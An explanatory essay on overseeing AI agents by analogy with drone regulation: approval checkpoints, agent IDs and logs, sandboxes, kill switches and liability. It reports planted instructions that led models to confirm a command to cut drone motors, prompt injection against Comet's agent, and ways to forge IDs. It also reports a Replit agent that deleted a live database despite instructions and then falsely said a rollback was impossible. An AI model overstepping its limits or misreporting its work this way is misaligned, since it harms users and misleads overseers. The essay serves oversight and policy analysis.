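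A request for confirmation also has to reach a person without passing through the agent. In the drone experiments, the server responded to a dangerous command by asking the model to confirm it with a one-time code. When the researchers planted an instruction to cut the motors, some models sent the code back, and the motors stopped. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a second step that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button for the operator, but they have not yet built one.

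Some oversight doesn't need to happen while the agent is running. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many tasks and then change the system or the way an organisation uses it. For example, a weekly list of every supplier whose bank details changed might reveal a fraud in which each request looked routine. The list would come too late to stop the first payment but could help prevent later ones.

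Companies can also measure whether their checkpoints work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends recording whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how heavy their workload is, and whether they recover, instead of just confirming that an approval button exists. The company with the invoice agent could regularly repeat its trial with wrong account numbers by adding a harmless fake request to the queue. If the manager approved the fake, the company would know that it was sending too many requests, or the wrong ones, before a real fraud got through.

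## Can an AI agent be identified, confined and stopped as a vehicle can?

Even if nobody can check every action an AI agent takes, its owner can limit the harm by identifying which agent acted, restricting what it can reach and stopping it. Regulators apply all three controls to drones through registration numbers, blocks of airspace and landing procedures. These controls work partly because a drone is a single object in one place, whereas an AI agent may run as several copies, pass work to other agents and change systems that its owner doesn't control.

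### What would an agent's ID identify?

A drone's Remote ID message links an aircraft in flight to an entry in a register. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI systems and compares it with an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. An agent's ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as documentation of the underlying system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or were created by it.

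Deciding what counts as one agent is harder than deciding what counts as one vehicle. A Boeing 747 is still the same aircraft when its crew or destination changes. Two copies of the same AI system may behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one. Chan and colleagues therefore assign an ID to each "instance", roughly one user's continuous session. Opening a new chat or asking the system to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. They tentatively suggest keeping the old ID when a user reopens a saved session, because the session's history may help explain what the system does next. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) gives a copied agent its own ID, since the copy will diverge from the original over time.

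Suppose the finance manager starts three copies of the invoice agent to save time, and each calls its own email agent. Six instances are now running, and all of them may have shut down by evening. If their IDs are linked, a supplier who receives a strange email could have it traced to the invoice agent behind it. Chan and colleagues describe a similar use against scam calls, in which police follow the links from many calling agents to the agent that created them, and then to its user. But a user can break a link by manually copying the text of an old session into a new one.

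An ID number alone doesn't show who is responsible for an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "identity binding" for linking an agent to a person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. An intermediary could keep the names private and release them for a legal investigation, as internet providers do with their customers' details.

Drones also have the advantage of national registers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours cryptographically generated identifiers, which are unique even though no central body issues them. An investigator with a unique identifier still needs a trustworthy way to find out whose agent it is.

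### Forged and missing IDs

A missing ID may be harder to notice on an AI agent than on a drone. People can still see a drone whose transmitter is switched off, but an agent without an ID may look like any other visitor to a website.

IDs can also be forged. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks: altering a genuine ID on its way to the recipient, creating a false one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can help against all three, although existing tools have weaknesses. The researchers warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because a forged one could lead to accusations against an innocent user.

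People who run their own agents can leave the ID off. A bank could refuse large transfers from agents without one, or limit how quickly an unidentified visitor can send requests, which would hardly affect a human customer. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. A lasting ID could let companies track an agent, and therefore its user, across many services, much as cookies track people across websites.

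*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor AI systems in use, verify facts about them or enforce limits on them. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but the paper found them reliable only if whoever runs the system cooperates and its users have no more than low or medium technical ability. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running the system itself. Agent IDs, like Remote ID, will therefore probably be useful mainly for tracing honest operators whose systems have gone wrong.

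### What activity logs add

An ID shows which agent was involved, and an activity log shows what it did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes that both the company running an agent and the services it uses keep logs. The company can see all the agent's inputs and outputs, but a service such as the bank sees only the requests it receives. An aircraft's flight recorder keeps its evidence in one place, whereas investigating the invoice agent might require records from the AI company, the email provider and the bank. A shared ID would help investigators match those records.

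Logs may contain trade secrets and personal data. Some cloud companies let certain customers opt out of logging if an automatic system checks their activity for abuse as it happens. This protects privacy, but the system catches only problems it can recognise immediately. If a fraud came to light three weeks later, investigators would have few records to examine.

### Does a shopping agent have to identify itself?

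A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, has tested whether a website operator can require AI agents to be identified. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label to Comet's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

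Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a similar California law, complaining that Perplexity failed to disclose when its AI agent was shopping. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Perplexity called this an "alarming expansion" of the law. In March 2026 a district court barred the agent from Amazon. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* An appeals court suspended the order the same month and overturned it on 4 August.

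The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet's agent takes screenshots of the page on the user's screen and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The law punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The judges held that the agent is a tool and not a person, so the user had accessed Amazon with the agent's help, and Perplexity probably had not. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

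In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) reports that both companies argued by analogy. Perplexity compared its agent to a browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the agent as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges chose neither comparison. They also considered two earlier cases, one about a company that caused messages to be sent on Facebook and one about a browser extension that passively collected data. Perplexity's agent did more than the extension, but with both, the company's servers had no direct contact with the website, and the judges treated that as decisive.

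That has little to do with oversight, though it may be a sensible way to decide who has broken into a computer. A shop might want to know whether anyone will look at an order before it goes through, and it can't learn that from the route the data takes.

The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to pass as people. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service, and the result might differ for an agent that contacts a shop directly from its maker's servers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September and left the August ruling in place. The case has returned to the district court. Drone law avoids much of this argument because the duty to broadcast an ID applies to the flight, regardless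 of who legally counts as the pilot. A similar duty for agents would probably need new legislation.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most recent edition, describes 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025.

| What the public documents show | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No default practice of disclosing that the agent is AI | 21 |
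| A stable label and internet addresses by which websites can recognise the agent | 7 |
| A label like that of an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Requests with a cryptographic signature | 1 |
| An isolated computing environment | 9 |
| No safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no described way to stop it | 4 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the one that signs its requests. A website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes, so another company's agent can't easily impersonate it. The signature was the closest thing in the Index to a working agent ID, but it identifies only the product, not the session or its user.

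Staufer and colleagues read public documents and didn't test the agents, so some agents may have safeguards that those documents don't describe. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some products have probably changed in the past year. Even so, a customer comparing agents would have had the same documents, and 135 of the Index's 240 safety entries contained no information. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

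### Why permissions are harder to check than a map

Under the FAA's proposal for long-distance drone flights, software would check that each drone stays inside its block of airspace. The check needs only the drone's current position and the edges of the block. An inspector can see the whole boundary on a map before take-off.

An agent's boundary is usually a list of permissions, such as which files it may open and which programs it may use. But permissions that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. The invoice agent needs to read suppliers' bank details and send suppliers email, so it can also email one supplier's bank details to another. An agent with ten tools can make 100,000 different sequences of five tool calls, even before counting what it puts in each call, so nobody can review them all in advance.

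The boundary can also move without any change to the agent's settings. If a colleague saves the payroll file in a folder that the invoice agent can read, the agent can read the payroll. If the email agent gains access to the company's customer records, the invoice agent can request them from it, whereas a drone's block of airspace doesn't grow when another drone receives a new permit.

Outsiders may be able to misuse permissions that an agent's owner granted for good reasons. Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found several prompt injection attacks on Comet's agent, some of which extracted data from connected services. The agent may need access to those services for its normal work, so a list of its permissions would not reveal the attack.

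An isolated computing environment, or sandbox, is more like a block of airspace. It is a separate computer, often a simulated one, that contains only what the task requires and has few outside connections. An inspector can list and test those connections. ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer of this kind, with limited network access for some of its tools. A sandbox suits an agent that writes and tests a program. The invoice agent could also match bills with orders inside one, but it needs a connection to the bank to pay the bills, and the sandbox can't contain a payment once it has gone through.

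An agent can also do its job badly without crossing any boundary. In the first trial of Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, the agent repeatedly sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Setting prices was part of its job, so checking its permissions would not have revealed a problem. A rule in the sales software against selling below cost would have prevented those losses, because software can compare a price with a fixed limit, just as it can a drone's position.

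### What happens when an agent stops halfway?

A driver who is unsure what to do can usually pull over, and a parked car needs no further decisions. A drone in flight is a better comparison for an agent, because cutting the drone's motors makes it fall. To stop safely, it has to land, which takes several steps planned in advance.

A kill switch also needs something to trigger it. Engineers can set triggers for quantities that software measures, as trading firms do with cut-offs for order size and price. But nobody can list in advance every way an agent might misunderstand an instruction such as "sort out the rest", and a misunderstanding may look like normal work in the log. A manager can press the switch without a preset trigger, but must first notice that something is wrong.

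The switch then has to stop everything the agent has started. Halting the invoice agent may leave the email agent writing to suppliers, and transfers scheduled for tomorrow will still go out. Chan and colleagues imagine a malfunctioning agent that floods online forums with messages. Each forum can block it, but it can move on to others. If the agent had an ID, several forums could report it to the company running it, and a company that responds to reports could shut it down. The Index found that some business platforms only let a customer stop all agents or withdraw the agent from use altogether. A customer might hesitate to stop every agent when only one is behaving oddly.

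*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests giving agents channels into online services that are separate from the ones people use. A bank could then close the agents' channel during an attack without affecting its human customers, rather like closing a block of airspace to drones. This would stop only the agents that used the channel, and many can already use websites made for people.

Even a switch that stops every part of an agent can cause disruption by leaving a task half finished. Suppose a company asks an agent to move 10,000 supplier records from an old database to a new one. The agent copies each record, checks it and deletes the original. The finance manager sees some garbled names and halts the agent after 6,000 records. The payment software still uses the old database, so it can't find the 6,000 suppliers whose records have moved. Letting the agent finish might have caused less disruption,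 but it might also have garbled more names.

The manager could roll back the change by restoring last night's backup, but the backup shows 35 invoices as unpaid that the company paid this morning. It no longer matches the bank's records, so unless somebody enters the 35 payments again, the company may pay those suppliers twice. At record 6,000, this agent has no "safe state" of the kind that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires, unless somebody has designed one.

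### Making it safe to stop

Engineers can often design a task so that an agent can be stopped safely partway through. An agent moving 10,000 records to a new database, for example, could copy them all without deleting anything. Staff would then compare the two databases and switch the payment software to the new one in a single step, called a cutover. If a manager halted the agent at record 6,000, the company could throw away the partial copy and keep using the old database. This approach takes more storage, and staff have to carry over any changes made to the old database during the copying.

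Delays can do the same for payments. If the payment software holds every order until 5 p.m., a manager who halts the agent at 3 p.m. can cancel all that day's payments. Each of these methods works only up to a certain point.

| Action | What makes it safe to stop | When this no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| Move records | Keep the old database | Staff delete it |
| Delete a file | Move it to a recycling folder first | Somebody empties the folder |
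| Pay a supplier | Hold the order for a few hours | The bank sends the money |
| Email a supplier | Hold the message in the outbox | The message goes out |

An incident in July 2025 shows the value of a backup and the weakness of written instructions. The software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

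The agent was able to change the live database, and the only safeguard was an instruction that it failed to follow. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate the databases developers use for testing from live ones. An inspector can check that separation, and an agent can't delete a database it can't reach. The backup gave Lemkin a safe state to return to, but an owner who believed the agent's report might never have used it. Information about which backups exist should therefore come from the system that stores them.

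Some actions have no safe state to return to. If the invoice agent sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the company can't make the stranger forget them by deleting the email. If the agent cancels an order by mistake, the supplier may have sold the goods to somebody else by the time the company notices. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that injures someone while operating a robot. For such actions, the company has to prevent the harm or pay compensation for it.

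Making actions easy to undo can also make people careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that if somebody else paid to reverse mistakes, developers would have less reason to build good oversight and users less reason to watch their agents. It suggests treating rollbacks like insurance, with users paying a premium or a share of each loss. The company with the invoice agent might then cover the first €500 of each payment the bank reversed, which would give the finance manager a reason to keep checking the list.

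## Who answers for an agent when nobody is at the controls?

When a company can't reverse an agent's payment, somebody has to bear the loss. Oversight rules usually assume that an identified person or organisation answers for a system. A legislature can make someone answerable just by naming them, even if they were asleep when the agent acted. But this helps prevent harm only if whoever is named could have done something to stop it.

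Suppose a fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice for €18,000, changes the account number, and emails it to the company with the 200 unpaid invoices. The goods have arrived, so the invoice matches an order and a delivery record. The agent treats the email as genuine, changes the supplier's bank details, and asks the finance manager to approve the payment. The request shows the right supplier and amount, but no account number. The manager, who has 40 requests to review that afternoon, approves it. By the time the real supplier asks for its money, the fraudster has emptied the account, and the bank owes no refund.

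The agent's provider offers a setting that holds any change of bank details until an employee phones the supplier. The setting is off by default, and the company left it off. The developer of the underlying model knew from tests that the model sometimes accepted forged emails, but told the provider about this only in general terms.

### The nearest person gets the blame

The manager is the obvious person to blame, because the manager's name is on the approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame whoever was operating an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

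One of her main cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. It later emerged that managers had ignored recurring blockages and cut corners on valve tests.

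Elish found similar coverage of Air France 447. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already started replacing the type of speed probe that froze. She traces part of the problem to certification, which counts an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Within days of the Uber crash in Tempe, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges.

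Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. News reports blamed the computer, not the technicians. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects operators to take the blame mostly when an accident attracts attention immediately. An agent's log makes it more likely that the manager who approved an action will be blamed, because anyone can find the approval in a minute, while tracing the mistake to a weakness in the model may take months.

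A few famous accidents can't show how common this pattern is, and Elish says she is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Formal inquiries have often spread the blame more widely. The NTSB criticised Uber as well as its operator, although prosecutors charged only the operator. The *Benavides* jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla, and investigators of the 737 MAX crashes scrutinised Boeing's assumptions.

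### The user as pilot or driver

The simplest rule would make users responsible for whatever their agents do, just as a pilot in command answers for a flight on autopilot. The user set the goal, benefits from the work and could have chosen not to use an agent. A victim can usually find the user, but may not know which companies built the agent. Users who expect to pay for mistakes also have a reason to supervise carefully.

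The main objection is that users may lack the knowledge or control they need to prevent the harm. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that accountability makes sense only when the same party has both. They say a user may not know about a risk because the supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier doesn't know about it either, or because it arises only when one company's technology interacts with another's. The threat of blame would not have helped the finance manager, because the request left out the crucial fact.

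The law does not usually hold people responsible for every failure of a tool or a human representative. Reed and colleagues point out that responsibility depends on whether the failure was foreseeable and what precautions the person took. A pilot is also trained on the particular aircraft, while the finance manager may have had an hour's demonstration.

"The user" can mean either the manager or the employer. Employers generally pay for their staff's honest mistakes, so the manager would be risking a job rather than €18,000. The employer also had much more of a pilot's authority than the manager did, because it chose the agent, connected it to the bank and gave one person 40 requests to check in an afternoon.

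### The company as manufacturer or operator

A second approach moves responsibility to the companies that build agents. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for harm caused by agents, takes its model from British law on automated vehicles, which protects the person in the car from liability for how the car drives itself. The brief's premise is that whoever has control should be liable. It sorts agents into five levels by how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and which outside tools they can access.

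At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user is mostly liable. At level 5, it decides and acts with very little human involvement, and much of the liability moves to the developer. The brief is less clear about level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to move at that level, but in a later passage, users are still in charge at level 3 and liability moves away from them only at levels 4 and 5.

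"Developer" here includes the company that trained the model and any companies that built a product on it. Interface proposes often holding them jointly responsible, so that a victim wouldn't have to work out which one made the mistake. It also predicts that the levels will improve design, because a company that faces more liability at level 5 has a reason to sell a level 4 agent with approval steps and an emergency stop.

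The comparison with cars is weakest when the user has configured the agent. A passenger in a self-driving car chooses little besides the destination. The company with the invoice agent chose the goal, connected the tools and let the agent edit supplier records, so it had more control over how the agent operated than a passenger has over the car.

This can produce a perverse result. The agent that paid the forged invoice needed approval for large payments, which would put it at about level 4. If the company had switched approval off, the agent would have moved to level 5, and the provider would have borne more of the loss even though its customer had removed a safeguard. Interface recognises that careless users might think they were "off the hook", and would still require them to take care in choosing and overseeing an agent. That is sensible, but it means the level alone can't determine who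 pays.

The brief also acknowledges that agents lack the official authorisation that self-driving cars need in Britain, so users must judge an agent's safety more carefully. The Automated Vehicles Act has a single threshold, although the brief presents British law as a gradual scale. The Act isn't fully in force yet, so there is little evidence of how well it divides liability.

The company operating the agent could answer for it instead, as the operating organisation would for drones under the FAA's Part 108 proposal. For the invoice agent, that company is the employer, which can change the agent's permissions or hire a second reviewer. The manager may have no power to do either. But the employer can't repair the model, so this arrangement works only if the provider has to answer for the product as delivered.

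### The agent as employee

The word "agent" suggests a third comparison. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can commit the principal to agreements with others. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law and economists' work on delegation to identify what can go wrong when an AI system acts for someone.

A human agent must stay within the authority the principal gave, interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask what they mean. The agent must also tell the principal about important facts, put the principal's interests first, and normally get consent before passing work to someone else. These duties explain well how the forged invoice should have been handled. A competent clerk told to "sort out the rest" would not have assumed that this included changing a supplier's bank details because of one email, and would have telephoned the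 supplier or asked the manager.

Making an AI agent comply is harder. Employers motivate people with pay and the fear of losing a job, but Kolt notes that AI agents don't necessarily respond to money. A developer could train an agent to value its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. The problem is also often a lack of competence. The invoice agent had nothing to gain from the fraud but failed to detect it.

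Supervision is difficult too, because companies often use agents for work they can't easily evaluate. Kolt warns that AI systems monitoring other agents may fail in the same ways.

Regulators already hold firms responsible for their staff, so they might treat agents as more staff. Reed and colleagues argue against this because agents are less predictable than employees, and they give three reasons:

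- An agent imitates reasoning about causes and may confuse cause with correlation. The invoice agent might treat a bill as genuine because it matches a delivery, which is true of nearly every bill it has seen.
- An agent from an outside supplier may accept risks that its user would not, and the user can't easily detect or correct this.
- An agent can't give a reliable explanation of its decisions.

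The first and third reasons are less decisive than they look, because human clerks also pay forged invoices and people often misremember why they did something. A stronger difference is that thousands of companies may use the same agent, while a gullible clerk works for only one. A forged email that fools the agent at one company may fool it at all of them, and no single employer can see the pattern. This is a good reason to involve the provider, which the comparison with employees leaves out.

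Comparing an AI agent to an employee also doesn't determine who pays for the harm it causes. An employer normally has to compensate outsiders whom its staff harm at work, even if the employer was careful. It can sometimes recover money from an employee who broke a duty, but an AI agent has no money and can't be sued. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) therefore treats agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and advises against applying it directly. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds that most of this work relies on the common law of countries such as the United States and Britain, and leaves out other legal traditions.

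### What the law now settles

Under California's Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the rule as narrow but targeted.

The first version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applied only to those who had developed or used the system. The final text also covers those who modified the system, and expressly preserves other defences. A defendant may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how far others were at fault.

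The statute therefore doesn't choose between the user and the developer. If the company sued the agent's provider in California, the provider couldn't argue that the agent had acted by itself, but it could argue that its customer had left the telephone check off. It might also argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's mistake, which would again use the agent's unpredictability as a defense. That argument should fail here because the model's developer had seen the same mistake in tests, but the company would first have to find out about the tests.

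European data protection authorities have rejected a similar excuse. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the regulator held it responsible for deploying the system and using the results. They caution that these duties are less strict in practice than on paper, because regulators are often more lenient with organisations that followed official guidance.

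The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closest to treating an agent as a manufactured product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. Victims must prove that a defective product caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale, for example from its own updates.

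But the Directive would not help the company recover its €18,000. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Purely financial losses don't count. A family could have a claim if its agent permanently deleted its photographs. A business whose agent paid a fraudster would have to rely on its contract with the provider or on national law. Interface warns that smaller companies often bear the legal burden because they have little power to negotiate such contracts.

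Britain's Senior Managers Regime requires financial firms to name in advance a senior manager responsible for each key area of their business. That manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined how this would work as AI systems take over more decisions. It found that the regime works well while people make the decisions, but oversight becomes harder when a person only approves what the AI system has prepared. When the system acts within set limits and a person watches the results, it may be difficult to show that anyone had meaningful control.

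Mills uses the same names for his five roles as Feng and colleagues, but assigns the third, consultant, differently. In his version the AI system is the consultant and a person decides, whereas in theirs the user is the consultant and the agent leads. His finding that the regime works at level 3 therefore doesn't apply to a level 3 agent on their scale.

No firm asked Mills to change who is accountable, but many wanted to know what "reasonable steps" would mean for an autonomous system. The review changes no rules, and the law firm A&O Shearman expected the accountability regime to stay the same and the FCA to clarify how it applies. Mills found that existing payment rules were written on the assumption that a person approves each payment, and recommended that the FCA develop a trusted way for agents to prove whom they act for and what they may do.

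A senior manager is less likely than the Uber operator to become a crumple zone. The manager usually has the authority to restrict an agent, slow it down or pay for more reviewers, which the operator lacked, and can escape blame by having taken reasonable steps. The regime covers only financial firms, so it wouldn't apply to the company with the invoice agent, but that company could copy the idea by making a director responsible for the agent's permissions.

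### Who pays for the forged invoice?

The real supplier still expects its €18,000, so the company will probably have to pay the bill a second time. The comparisons lead to different views of who should ultimately bear that cost.

| Comparison | Who bears the loss | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| User as pilot or driver | The company, while the manager gets the blame | The manager never saw the account number |
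| Provider as manufacturer | The provider and the company share it | The company left the telephone check off |
| Company as operator | The company | It can't repair the model |
| Agent as employee | The company, even if everyone there was careful | The agent can't repay anything |

The company bears at least part of the loss in every row, so the main difference between the comparisons is who would have a reason to change something. Blaming the manager would achieve the least, because a more suspicious manager might have phoned the supplier but could hardly do that for all 40 requests.

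The company could have prevented the fraud by switching on the telephone check or by letting only a clerk edit bank details. The provider could have protected all its customers by turning the check on by default and showing account changes in every approval request. The model's developer could have given the provider its test results, which might have persuaded the provider to make those changes.

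Responsibility also depends on the type of forgery. If the email would have fooled a careful clerk, it is hard to call the agent defective, and the company should probably bear most of the loss. If the email contained hidden instructions that a clerk would never have seen or obeyed, the provider bears much more responsibility.

Reed and colleagues suggest a principle that fits these facts better than any single comparison. The regulated firm would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also consider what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. For the forged invoice, the company would answer for the permissions it chose and the workload it gave the manager, the provider for its default settings and the design of the approval request, and the developer for the weakness it had found and barely mentioned.

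Dividing responsibility this way would be fair but expensive. Three companies could spend more than €18,000 arguing about their shares, and a small business might give up and absorb the loss. British law on automated vehicles avoids this problem for crash victims by having an insurer pay them first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Interface suggests similar insurance for agents. An insurer that handled hundreds of these claims would also be better able than any one customer to notice that the same forged email kept working on the same agent.
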